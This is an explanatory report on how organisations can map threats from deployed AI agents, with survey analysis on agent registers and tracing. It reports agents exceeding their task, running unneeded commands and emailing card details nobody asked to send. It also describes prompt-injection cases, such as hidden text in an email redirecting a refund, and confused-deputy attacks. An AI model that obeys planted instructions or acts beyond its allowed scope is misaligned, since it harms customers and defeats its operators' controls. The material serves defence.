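# Why security leaders often lack a threat map for newly deployed AI agents, and how to build a first one

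## AI agents in a company, and what a threat inventory is

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human intervention. A tool is anything the agent can call to read data or to act, such as an email account, a database or a payment system. Companies use agents to handle customer support, approve purchases, write and deploy code, and analyse security alerts. An agent may issue a mistaken refund before anyone can stop it, whereas a person still decides what to do with a chatbot's wrong answer.

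Agents are therefore a concern for the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security. The CISO's team needs to know which agents exist, what each one can reach, how it could cause harm and whether anything would stop it. A threat inventory, or threat map, records this for every agent in the organisation.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose an online retailer runs an agent that reads support email, looks up customer accounts and issues refunds. A customer emails to say that a kettle arrived broken. The email's arrival is the trigger, the event that starts the agent. A schedule or a request from another agent can also be a trigger. The program that hosts the agent then puts together a single text, the prompt. It contains the developers' instructions (refund damaged goods, be polite, pass anything over £200 to a person), a description of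 each tool, whatever the agent has kept in memory about this customer, and the email.

The language model reads the prompt and outputs a request to use one of the tools, such as the account lookup, with an order number filled in. The model cannot open the database itself, so the host program makes the call, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The model may then request the refund tool, and after that write a reply to the customer. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, base their whole analysis on the tool call, because that is where a model's text affects another system.

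An agent's memory lasts beyond a single run. If the agent stores a note that a customer is allowed refunds without a receipt, that note can appear in the prompt on the next run, whether or not it is true.

The database and the payment system check who is making a request, so the agent also needs credentials. A non-human identity is an account, key or token used by software rather than a person. Companies already had many of these before agents, for tasks such as overnight backups. NHIMG's *Agent Identity*, an entry in an industry glossary, places an agent's identity in the same category.

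Credentials are easy to undercount because an agent picks up whatever access its environment already has. For this reason, *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) includes the environment in its model of an agent, along with the language model, its tools and the privileges available to them. If the retailer's agent can run commands on a server where an engineer once left a key to the entire customer database, the agent has that key too, even though nobody decided to grant it.

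Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July. Downloads are a poor count of users because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Surapani and colleagues cite a more useful figure of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. With so many tools ready to connect, an agent that can only read files may gain the ability to send email within a month.

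### How agents differ from ordinary software

The retailer's old refund form stored whatever a customer typed in the comments box as a comment, then moved on to the next step its developer had written. An agent receives its instructions and the customer's words in the same text, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two. Prompt injection is an attack that gets the agent to follow instructions planted in text it reads. For example, a fraudster could send the support mailbox a complaint with a line hidden in white text on a white background, telling the agent to refund order 5512 to a new card.

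In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a sentence in a CV ordering the recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web page runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

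Goel tried the attack on a simple agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by planting instructions in the files it had to read. The agent strayed beyond its task in nine runs out of ten. The experiment was tiny and used a bare agent and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so the rate does not apply to a well-defended product. Even so, in August 2026 practitioners ranked the attack first, for the third year running, in the list of language-model risks published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Recorded incidents remain relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

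The order of an agent's actions is also not fixed in advance. A reviewer can read the code of the old refund form and work out what it will do in each case. In an agent, the model picks each step after it gets the result of the last one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions. Goel's agent showed similar variation, running commands on the machine in four out of ten runs for a job that needed only reading and writing files. Because a security team cannot list in advance everything an agent will do, an inventory starts from the agent's tools and credentials, which set the outer limit of what it could do.

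Tools that are harmless alone can also leak data when an agent uses them together. A file reader can't send data out of the company by itself, but an agent that also has an email tool can send what it reads. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a leak, which involved no attacker. A user asked an agent to email an outside auditor the payment date and amount from a transaction record. The file reader returned the whole record, and the agent sent the auditor the card number and security code as well.

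Lin and colleagues then searched for such leaks systematically. They counted a test as a leak if the outside recipient received any data from the source that the user had not asked to send and the task did not require. Across five existing agents, including Codex and Claude Code, they found leaks in 759 of 2,337 tests (32%). That rate may not hold for everyday tasks, because they designed the prompts to move data from a reading tool to a sending tool, and a panel of language models judged the results. But the retailer's agent also has both kinds of tool, since it looks up accounts and writes to customers.

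### The confused deputy

The damage a prompt injection can do depends on what the agent has the power to do. Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case of a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory, which also held the billing file. A user who had no right to change the billing file gave its name as the destination for some debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills.

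A simple question can be enough to trick an agent into misusing its access. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who has no access to the personnel database and asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The agent has access for administrative work, and if it runs the query, it becomes a confused deputy, using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

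The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, in their guidance of May 2026, work through a longer hypothetical case about a procurement agent:

1. A company deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers.
2. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files. It reviews those permissions once, at launch.
3. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and accept it without checks.
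4. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, one that the company considered low-risk.
5. The attacker now has the agent's privileges within reach. Carefully worded requests get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do, and no alert goes off.
6. The audit log records all of this under the agent's own trusted identity, and the company is slow to notice.

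The log looks legitimate because every entry in it is accurate. An entry might show the time, the procurement agent's account, a supplier number, a payment approval and a note that the account had permission, but not where the request came from. A valid credential doesn't establish whose authority the agent is using, for what task or through which chain of delegation, and Surapani and colleagues argue that a system has to establish all three.

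*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the confused deputy separately from token theft, in which an attacker copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else. A company that discovers a theft can cancel the credential and issue a new one, but this doesn't help with a confused deputy, which uses its own credential from its usual server.

The standard defence is least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its task requires. The Five Eyes agencies describe a calendar bot that breaks this principle because it can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. David C relays a stricter rule of thumb, that a model processing information from some party should have no more privileges than that party. This rule is hard for the retailer to follow because its agent has to read strangers' email and refund some of them. The retailer can still put limits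 in ordinary code outside the model, such as a cap on each refund and a rule that money goes back only to the card that paid.

Nobody has a general method for choosing such limits. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when the actions it will need to take may not be fully predictable at deployment. Their question appears in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

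### Agent register, threat inventory and risk register

An agent register lists an organisation's agents, with the owner, credentials, tools and data for each. An unregistered agent, which people in the industry often call a shadow agent, is one that runs in the organisation but that the security team has not recorded. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent not in it.

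A threat inventory adds to the agent register the ways each agent could cause harm, the controls in place and the evidence that those controls work. A risk register is broader. It can cover fires, lawsuits and failed suppliers as well as computer security, and managers use it to decide which risks to accept, which to spend money reducing and who is responsible for each.

| Document | Question it answers | Possible entry for the refund agent |
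|---|---|---|
| Agent register | Which agents run here, who owns them and what can they reach? | Customer service owns it; it reads the support mailbox and customer accounts, issues refunds and sends replies |
| Threat inventory | How could each agent cause harm, what would stop it, and has anyone checked? | Hidden text in an email redirects a refund; the payment system refunds only the original card; the security team tested this in June |
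| Risk register | Which risks does the company accept, and who answers for the others? | Refund fraud through automated support; the head of customer service answers for it and reviews it each quarter |

A company can have a risk register with a line for "misuse of AI" and still have no threat inventory. The line shows the board that somebody is responsible for the risk, but it isn't specific enough for an engineer to work out which permission to remove. Only the more serious threats in an inventory need to go into the risk register.

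In its simplest form, a row of the threat inventory looks like this:

| Agent and owner | What it can reach | How it could cause harm | Controls in place | Evidence that they work | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| &nbsp; | &nbsp; | &nbsp; | &nbsp; | &nbsp; | &nbsp; |

Each row covers one way one agent could cause harm, so the refund agent needs separate rows for the redirected refund, account details that slip into a reply, and a false note in memory. The first two columns come straight from the agent register. The evidence column stays empty until someone has tested the control.

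## How many security teams cannot list their agents

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, between about half and four fifths of respondents did not claim to have a complete, up-to-date list of their organisation's AI agents. The range is wide because the questions and respondents differed between surveys. Companies that sell software for finding, monitoring or restricting agents sponsored nearly all the surveys, and alarming results help them sell it. The best-designed survey comes from the UK government, but it covers AI in general.

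### Who has a list

Okta, which sells software for managing accounts and logins, came closest to asking CISOs directly whether they could list their agents. For its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 306 CISOs and other senior security executives rated their agreement with three statements: that they knew where their agents were, what systems the agents could connect to, and what the agents could do. Okta ran the survey with the research firm Apprize360 Intelligence and finalised the data in June 2026. A third of the respondents were in the UK and a quarter in Japan, with smaller groups in the US, France, Canada and Germany.

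According to Okta, 47% were confident that they could identify all their agents, 46% that they could control what agents access, and 45% that they could authorise what individual agents do. Fewer than 30% agreed strongly. The three results are too close to rank, since even a random sample of 306 people would have a margin of error of five to six points. The 46% may also overstate how many have control, because an executive can agree with "I know what my agents can connect to" without being able to cut the connection.

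The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025 for Strata, a company that sells identity software. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 21% kept a register of agents that updates in real time, 32% kept one that does not, 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure.

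So 53% had a register of some kind. The 21% excludes companies that update their register every night. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that only 40% of the organisations had agents in production, so some of those without a register may have had few agents to list.

In an August 2026 report for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents, the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) found that lists of agents were more common. EMA surveyed 202 technology and security leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, they all worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

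EMA concluded that 47% of organizations could not reliably list all their agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 53% had an automated central inventory, 18% kept one by hand and 28% had only partial visibility. EMA therefore counted every manual list as unreliable. That is fair for a bank with hundreds of agents, but it also puts a company with six agents and a careful spreadsheet in the 47%. Excluding organizations with manual lists, the share falls to 28%.

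Two more sellers of security software, Akto and Rubrik, asked similar questions. Akto surveyed just over 100 security leaders for *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025). Rubrik surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* notes that Rubrik thinks its own result is probably an overestimate.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted as knowing the agents | Share |
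|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata | 285 | A register that updates in real time | 21% |
| Akto | 100+ | A fully maintained inventory | 21% |
| Rubrik, in Security MEA | 1,600+ | Full visibility into agents | 23% |
| Okta | 306 | Confidence of identifying all agents | 47% |
| EMA for Cequence, in SecurityInfoWatch | 202 | An automated central inventory | 53% |

The rise from 21% in 2025 to 53% in August 2026 is not evidence of progress, because the two surveys sampled different groups. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed organisations of all sizes, including some without any agents, while EMA chose large companies that were already working on agents.

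### Confident teams that find unknown agents

Executives who say they know where their agents are could be wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 for Token Security, which sells software that discovers agents. Of those surveyed, 68% were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents, but 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so several times.

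These two percentages put a lower limit on how many people were both confident and surprised. If 68% were confident, 32% were not. Even if every one of the unconfident had found an unknown agent, they would account for only 32 of the 82 points. The other 50 must come from the confident group:

68% + 82% − 100% = 50%

At least half of all respondents, about 209 people, had therefore found an unknown agent and still expressed high confidence. That minimum is nearly three quarters of the confident group. If confidence were unrelated to finding unknown agents, the overlap would be 56% of respondents, and it can't exceed 68%.

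The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) treats these answers as evidence that organisations see less than they think. Some of the answers could instead come from teams that check their systems often. A team that scans every week has good reason to feel confident, and it will find unknown agents that a team that never looks would miss. The discoveries were also spread over a year, while respondents reported their confidence as of January. Either way, organisations keep finding agents that nobody had reported to the security team.

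According to the headline of the survey's press release, 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents. But the respondents reported agents they had already found. A questionnaire can't measure how many are still running undiscovered, because respondents don't know about them.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey for Zenity, another seller of agent security, has a similar problem. It reports that 54% of organisations said they had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range that puts a company with one in the same group as a company with ninety. And if a respondent can count an unsanctioned agent, somebody in the organisation already knows about it, so it may be on the register even though nobody approved it.

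Confidence also falls when the question is more specific. Illumio, which sells software that limits connections between systems, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

SecurityInfoWatch reports that EMA found a wider gap. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least moderately confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. Wording explains part of both gaps, because "moderately confident" is easy to agree to and "every action" is a demanding standard. But the same people answered both questions in each survey, so neither gap can come from comparing well-run companies with badly run ones.

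Okta's German respondents fit the pattern. They were more confident in their oversight of agents than respondents in any other country, yet 58% placed their own organisation in the lower two of four maturity levels. There were only about 26 of them, so this is weak evidence about Germany as a whole.

### Whether anyone can trace what an agent did

Someone investigating a suspicious refund has to know which agent issued it and who asked for it. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that only 28% of respondents in the Strata survey could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system everywhere their agents ran, and another 46% could do so in some places. Among EMA's respondents, 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what one agent had done in the past 30 days.

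Pogorelec's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) covers a November report by Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, in which 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions. In finance, the figure was 46%. The survey asked about past failures rather than ability, and people are better at recalling a failed investigation than at judging how a future one would go. But 40% may be too low, because some companies may never have tried to reconstruct an agent's actions.

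Unlike the other survey sponsors here, ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, does not sell agent-security software. It polled more than 3,400 people and released early results in March. Only 43% had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. One in five did not know how people in their organisation oversee AI decisions. ISACA has its own commercial interest, since it sells courses and qualifications in auditing AI, and its questions covered all AI systems, not just agents. But its results are close to those of the software companies.

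Cisco, whose Splunk business sells monitoring software, published the *Splunk State of Observability* on 20 October 2026. Its 2,050 respondents in IT operations and engineering make it the largest of the autumn surveys by number of technical staff, but it had no question about lists of agents. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents said nobody in their organisation had clear responsibility for monitoring AI. This may help explain why registers are missing, but it doesn't show how many organisations lack one.

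### Incident rates from 29% to 95%

The surveys disagree most about how often agents cause trouble. The highest figure comes from Trellix, a security company that surveyed 600 CISOs. Pogorelec's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that "AI agent insider risk" showed up at 95% of their companies. Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (2026) covers a report for which ServiceNow, a business software company, polled cybersecurity leaders.

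| Sponsor | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trellix, in Pogorelec | "AI agent insider risk" | 95% |
| ServiceNow (UK), in Kelly | An agent-related security incident in the past year | 88% |
| Illumio, in Lagonsin | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% |
| Token Security, in Cloud Security Alliance | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Cequence, in TechInformed | An agent acting outside its intended scope or access | 65% |
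| Zenity, in Cloud Security Alliance | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Cequence, in TechInformed | An out-of-scope action with measurable impact | 29% |

Much of the spread comes from what each company chose to count. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists the events behind Illumio's 76%. The most common, at 35%, was an AI recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed, so a bad suggestion counts as a "warning sign" even if an engineer rejects it. More serious events were less common: 26% said an agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, and 24% said AI had reached data it should not have.

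The two 65% results measure different things, so they do not confirm each other. According to TechInformed, EMA's figure combines the 29% of organisations that suffered a measurable impact with the 36% that caught the problem first. More than half of the organisations with an out-of-scope action therefore escaped harm. In the Token Security survey, every respondent with an incident reported some business impact, most often exposed data. Those respondents probably used "incident" only for events that did damage. If so, Token Security's 65% is comparable to EMA's 29%.

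Sponsors sometimes exaggerate the results further. In the Zenity survey, only 8% said that their agents never exceed their permissions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In a statement on Business Wire, this became violations that are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", even though 53% of the respondents had said that violations happen "occasionally" or "sometimes".

The meaning of "agent" varies just as much. In autumn 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance collected survey responses for both Strata and Zenity. In the Strata survey, 40% of organisations had agents in production. In Zenity's, 43% said more than half of their employees used agents regularly. These results are hard to reconcile unless many of Zenity's respondents counted chat assistants as agents.

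The same doubt applies to the agents that Token Security's respondents discovered. The most common place to find one was an internal automation or scripting environment (51%), so some may have been ordinary scripts with no language model choosing their actions.

### The official survey

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) is much more carefully designed than any of the commercial surveys, although it does not ask about agents. The research company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses, mostly by telephone, between August and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match UK businesses by size, sector and region. The survey leaves out sole traders and businesses with no computers or online presence.

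Only 21% of businesses had adopted any AI tools. Another 4% were in the process and 6% were actively considering it, which makes 31% in all. Of that 31%, 24% had security practices for managing the risks of AI:

0.31 × 0.24 ≈ 0.07

So about 7% of all UK businesses had such practices. Most of the other 93% had no plans for AI. The concern is the 24% of all businesses that were using or considering AI but did not report any security practices for it. Some of these had not yet adopted AI, and about half planned to introduce security practices within a year.

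Business size matters a great deal. Most UK businesses have fewer than ten employees, and few of those have a CISO who could answer Okta's questions. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, 45% had adopted AI tools, still far below the 99% of organisations in Palo Alto Networks' survey that used agents in software development.

ServiceNow's result looks weakest when compared with the official survey, which found that 43% of businesses, and 69% of large ones, had noticed any breach or attack in the past year, including failed attempts. For 88% of UK firms to have had an incident with an agent, the number using AI would have had to multiply several times within months. More likely, ServiceNow polled firms that were big enough to employ a cybersecurity leader and were already using agents.

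The official survey also has limits. Its questions group a translation tool with an agent that has access to the payment system, and the interviews ended in December 2025, before a year of rapid deployment. In each business, the survey interviewed the person responsible for cyber security. If sales staff had connected an agent to the customer database without telling that person, the business could have been counted among the 45% for which AI was "not relevant", an error that random sampling does not correct.

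Many businesses also lacked a more basic list than a register of AI agents. Only 29% had a list of their critical assets, the systems and data they most need to protect. Even among large businesses, the figure was 70%.

### Which findings hold up

Token Security, Strata and Zenity each paid for its own survey and helped write the questions, while the Cloud Security Alliance did the analysis. Token Security (2026) wrote that the results "confirmed what we've suspected". A sponsor can influence a survey without falsifying anything, by choosing questions about problems its product solves and putting the most worrying result in the headline.

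Self-selection is harder to correct. People who have just found a stray agent may be keener to answer a survey about them. Suppose they were four times as likely as everyone else to answer the Token Security survey. The odds among respondents were 82 to 18, or about 4.6 to 1. Dividing by four gives 1.14 to 1, which would make the true share 53%. For the true share to be 10%, people who had found a stray agent would have to be about forty times as likely to answer. The 82% could easily be far too high, but such discoveries are unlikely to be rare among organisations that use agents.

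The evidence that organisations struggle to trace agents' actions is stronger. ISACA, which doesn't sell agent-security software, got a result close to those of EMA, Illumio and Palo Alto Networks, even though they all worded the question differently. Probably about half of organisations with agents can't fully account for what an agent did.

A CISO who wants to know whether the register is complete has to search for agents that are not on it, because confidence is a poor substitute for a count. The incident rates depend too much on definitions to support any estimate of how often agents cause harm. None of the commercial percentages applies to companies in general.

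Most CISOs would still worry about what their agents can access even if they had a complete register. Okta's survey found high concern about excessive access and permissions among about 80% of those who were fully confident that they knew where their agents were, compared with 81% of all respondents. The fully confident group was small, probably fewer than 92 people, and Okta sells a product for restricting access.

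Their worry is still reasonable, because a team can know where an agent runs without knowing every credential it can obtain there, such as the forgotten database key on the retailer's server.

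## Why agents escape the security team's view

Security teams usually hear about new software because its owner needs something from them, such as approval for a purchase, a server to run it on or an account. An agent can often start work without any of these. It may arrive inside software the company already owns and sign in with an existing account. Even an agent that passes a review can gain new tools afterwards, and managers under pressure to deploy quickly have little reason to submit it for a second review.

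### Ways in that bypass review

Randolph Barr, the CISO of Cequence Security, says in SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* (2026) that launching an application used to require engineers or the IT department, but now "anyone with a browser can wire up an agent over lunch." He thinks this has removed a checkpoint. Cequence sells protection for agents, so Barr has a reason to stress the danger, but people can indeed launch agents without engineers or IT. Agents bypass different checkpoints depending on how they enter the organization.

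Suppliers add some agents to software the company already uses. The retailer's security team may have checked its customer-records software thoroughly before the company bought it in 2022. Four years later, the supplier adds an agent that reads those records and drafts emails. CSO Online's *The CISO's guide to responding to shadow AI* (2026) reports that suppliers often switch on such features without telling their customers. The usual control is a review of each new supplier, so an agent added to an existing product doesn't trigger one. The agent can then use whatever permissions the product already had.

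Business staff build other agents themselves. On low-code platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Power Automate, a finance manager can assemble an agent by picking triggers and tools from menus. Companies normally test engineers' software and review its code before release, but the finance manager's agent doesn't go through that process. According to Enterprise DNA, the security company Nokod found that security teams could see only 44% of the apps, automations and agents that business staff had built on these platforms.

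Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex run on developers' laptops, often with the developer's access to files and saved keys. The company may have approved the assistant, but a developer can give it a new job by writing instructions in a text file. Workday's *Is Your AI Leaking?* points out that agents in the form of scripts, text instructions or settings inside approved applications do not appear in a standard software inventory. Such an inventory lists installed programs, so it shows the assistant, which the company already knows about, but not the instructions the developer has written for it.

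An engineer can also turn an ordinary script into an agent by adding a few dozen lines of code and an API key, a string of characters that lets the script use an online language model. A nightly job that used to copy invoices can then start deciding which ones to pay. It runs on the same server and under the same account as before, so the engineer doesn't have to ask anyone for a new server or account.

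Many agents also need access to somebody's email or calendar, and an employee can grant it in seconds. The agent requests access through a consent screen using OAuth, a standard for delegating access. When the employee clicks "Allow", the email service issues a token that lets the agent into the mailbox without a password. The Next Web's *Shadow AI is already inside your company* notes that this screen can replace both the procurement meeting and the security review. The token also weakens the login check because, even if the employee proved their identity with a password and a phone, it often keeps working until somebody revokes it.

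The Cloud Security Alliance asked respondents to the Token Security survey where unknown agents most often turned up:

| Where unknown agents turned up | Share |
|---|---|
| Internal automation or scripting environments | 51% |
| Language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins | 47% |
| Software services with built-in automation | 40% |
| Workflows created by developers | 40% |

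The shares add up to 178%, so many respondents chose more than one place. The categories overlap, since a developer's script could count in both the first and the last. The differences between them are also too small to show which route is most common. Still, the results suggest that a checkpoint on any single route would miss a large share of the agents.

### What the logs show when an agent borrows an account

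When an agent works through an employee's account, a system can often confirm that an action was authorised without showing whether the person or the agent began it, according to Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access. For example, a log might show that a sales manager exported 4,000 customer records and that her account had permission, whether she exported them herself or an agent did it through her account.

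Aembit also paid for the survey behind a widely repeated statistic, that 68% of organisations cannot tell agents' actions from people's. The Cloud Security Alliance collected the survey's 228 responses online from IT and security professionals in January 2026. According to Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload*, the 68% could not "very clearly" distinguish the two, but the headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) omits "very". The 68% would therefore include anyone who could distinguish them fairly well, so the share who cannot tell at all must be smaller.

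The survey's figures on accounts are more informative, because they show where the confusion comes from:

| How the agent signs in | Organisations that do this | Name in the log | What an investigator may be unable to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A workload identity, which is an account for a running program | 52% | The program | Who asked the agent to act |
| A shared service account | 43% | The shared account | Which agent or script acted |
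| An employee's login | 31% | The employee | Whether the employee or the agent acted |

These shares add up to more than 100%, so some organisations use more than one method. BankInfoSecurity's *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026) describes the same difficulty with shared API keys, which make it hard to tell which agent acted and what data it reached.

In Okta's survey of security executives, 21% of organisations relied on shared credentials or on service accounts with broad permissions. Another 20% left each agent to the team that deployed it, and a quarter treated agents exactly as they treat employees. Okta's 21% may be lower than the 43% in the Aembit survey because Okta asked how organisations govern agents' access, while a company could count towards the 43% even if only a few of its agents shared an account.

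Busy teams like borrowed accounts because nobody has to request a new one. These accounts also undermine least privilege, because the sales manager's account has the access she needs for her whole job, while the agent may need only her calendar. In the Aembit survey, 74% of respondents said agents often receive more access than necessary.

Sharing an account also makes an agent harder to stop. The most common way to contain an agent, named by 49% of those respondents, is to disable its identity or revoke its tokens. If ten programs share the account, this stops all ten, and a security team may hesitate to stop a misbehaving agent if that also halts the payroll job.

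Security teams may not be able to find an agent through its logs. Hanah-Marie Darley of Geordie AI, another seller of agent security, told CSO Online that some agent platforms produce no logs at all. Coding agents can also overwrite the log of an earlier session when somebody replays it. Where logs do exist, an agent's activity should stand out under one person's name. CSO Online's *Runtime* (2026) estimates that an employee typically produces 50 to 100 log events in two hours and that an agent can produce 10 to 20 times as many, or 500 to 2,000.

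Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, argues in the same article that existing monitoring software can trace an action on a computer back to the agent application that started it. This would help with a coding assistant on a laptop, but not with an agent that runs on a software supplier's servers, where the retailer can't install that software.

### Changes after approval

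A register entry that was correct at review can be wrong two months later. Suppose the security team approves the refund agent in March, when it can read email, look up accounts and issue refunds. In May a developer connects it to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents, so that it can check delivery dates. The server may also offer many other tools.

*Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an analysis by Reco, which sells agent security, of 500 publicly available MCP servers. Half could run commands directly on the computer, more than eight in ten could read or write local files, and about three quarters could connect to outside systems. Reco adds that developers often get these servers from marketplaces with no review step. The sample shows how much a single connection could add to what the March reviewer approved, though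 it doesn't show which servers companies install.

Permission checks can go out of date in a similar way. Some systems look up what an agent may do once, when it starts, and keep the answer. If the retailer withdraws the agent's right to change customers' addresses on Tuesday, an agent that started on Monday may go on changing them until someone restarts it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical example in which this flaw helps an attacker:

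1. A company deploys an agent to sort customer-support requests and retrieve account information.
2. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier, without a thorough review of the component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up.
3. An attacker takes over the component.
4. The agent relies on its stored permissions and runs account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time.
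5. Because the company has not separated its agents from one another, the attacker moves on to the ones that handle billing and refunds.

A company that checked permissions at every call could stop this attack at the fourth step.

Some agents also create others. An agent preparing a sales report might start one sub-agent to search the customer database and another to write the text, then discard both. The register lists only the approved agent, so an investigator who later tries to find out what read the database may find no entry for the sub-agent.

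The software trade group BSA told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that agents' switching between tools makes "static policy enforcement" (applying fixed rules) difficult, according to Cybersecurity Dive. For example, rules written for one tool at a time don't cover a leak that involves two tools.

A company that watches its network closely may still not see the tool calls. Traditional monitoring relies on checkpoints where employees log in, reach the internet or move data out of the company. CSO Online reports that agents frequently bypass these checkpoints because they connect directly to other systems through programming interfaces and MCP. When an agent on a software supplier's servers calls a cloud email service, the data travels between those two providers without crossing the company's network. Either provider may keep a record, but the company has to know about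 the connection before it can ask for one.

Access that starts out too broad also tends to stay broad. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, told Zorz that companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt the work that made it useful. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." In Illumio's survey, only a quarter of respondents named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, making it the least-chosen option. Illumio sells software that enforces such limits, so it has a reason to highlight the result.

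The same neglect continues after an agent finishes its work. Only 21% of respondents to the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents. An agent built for a Christmas promotion could still have its credentials the following summer, after everyone who remembers it has moved to other work.

### Pressure to deploy

These gaps would matter less if staff told the security team about every new agent, but slow approval gives them a reason not to. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a report for which Amazon Web Services (AWS) interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations over nine months. Several of the organisations still used approval processes designed for six-month IT projects. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for permission, some teams stop asking. AWS benefits when companies adopt AI faster, but teams have this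 incentive to avoid slow approval regardless of who reports it.

Chris Sedore, the chief information officer of Boston University, which doesn't sell AI, gave a similar account. Sedore estimated that 40% to 50% of people there use AI at least weekly, partly through systems the university provides, with "some of it going rogue."

Pressure also comes from senior management and the board. Only 31% of the executives in Okta's survey felt fully aligned with them on how much AI risk to accept. The US figure was 12%, but that is roughly five people out of about 43. Across the whole survey, 46% thought their boards saw AI security as something that helps the business. A CISO in that position will struggle to delay a launch just to get an agent registered.

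Okta also asked respondents to rate their organisations' maturity. Those at the lowest level were just beginning to discover how they used AI and had no formal rules for agents' identities. Among these, 61% put innovation before security, compared with 48% of all organisations, and 25% reported extensive unapproved AI, compared with 13%. Haste may have left them without controls, or they may have started later and not yet built any. One survey can't show which explanation is right, but in Illumio's survey 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

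Security teams often lack the people and contacts to catch up. In Okta's survey, 39% of respondents named budget and headcount as a barrier to securing AI, and 33% named the separation between AI and security teams. That separation makes the register harder to keep, because the security team has to maintain it but the AI team builds the agents and knows which ones exist. Respondents, especially those in Canada, also named missing industry standards as a barrier.

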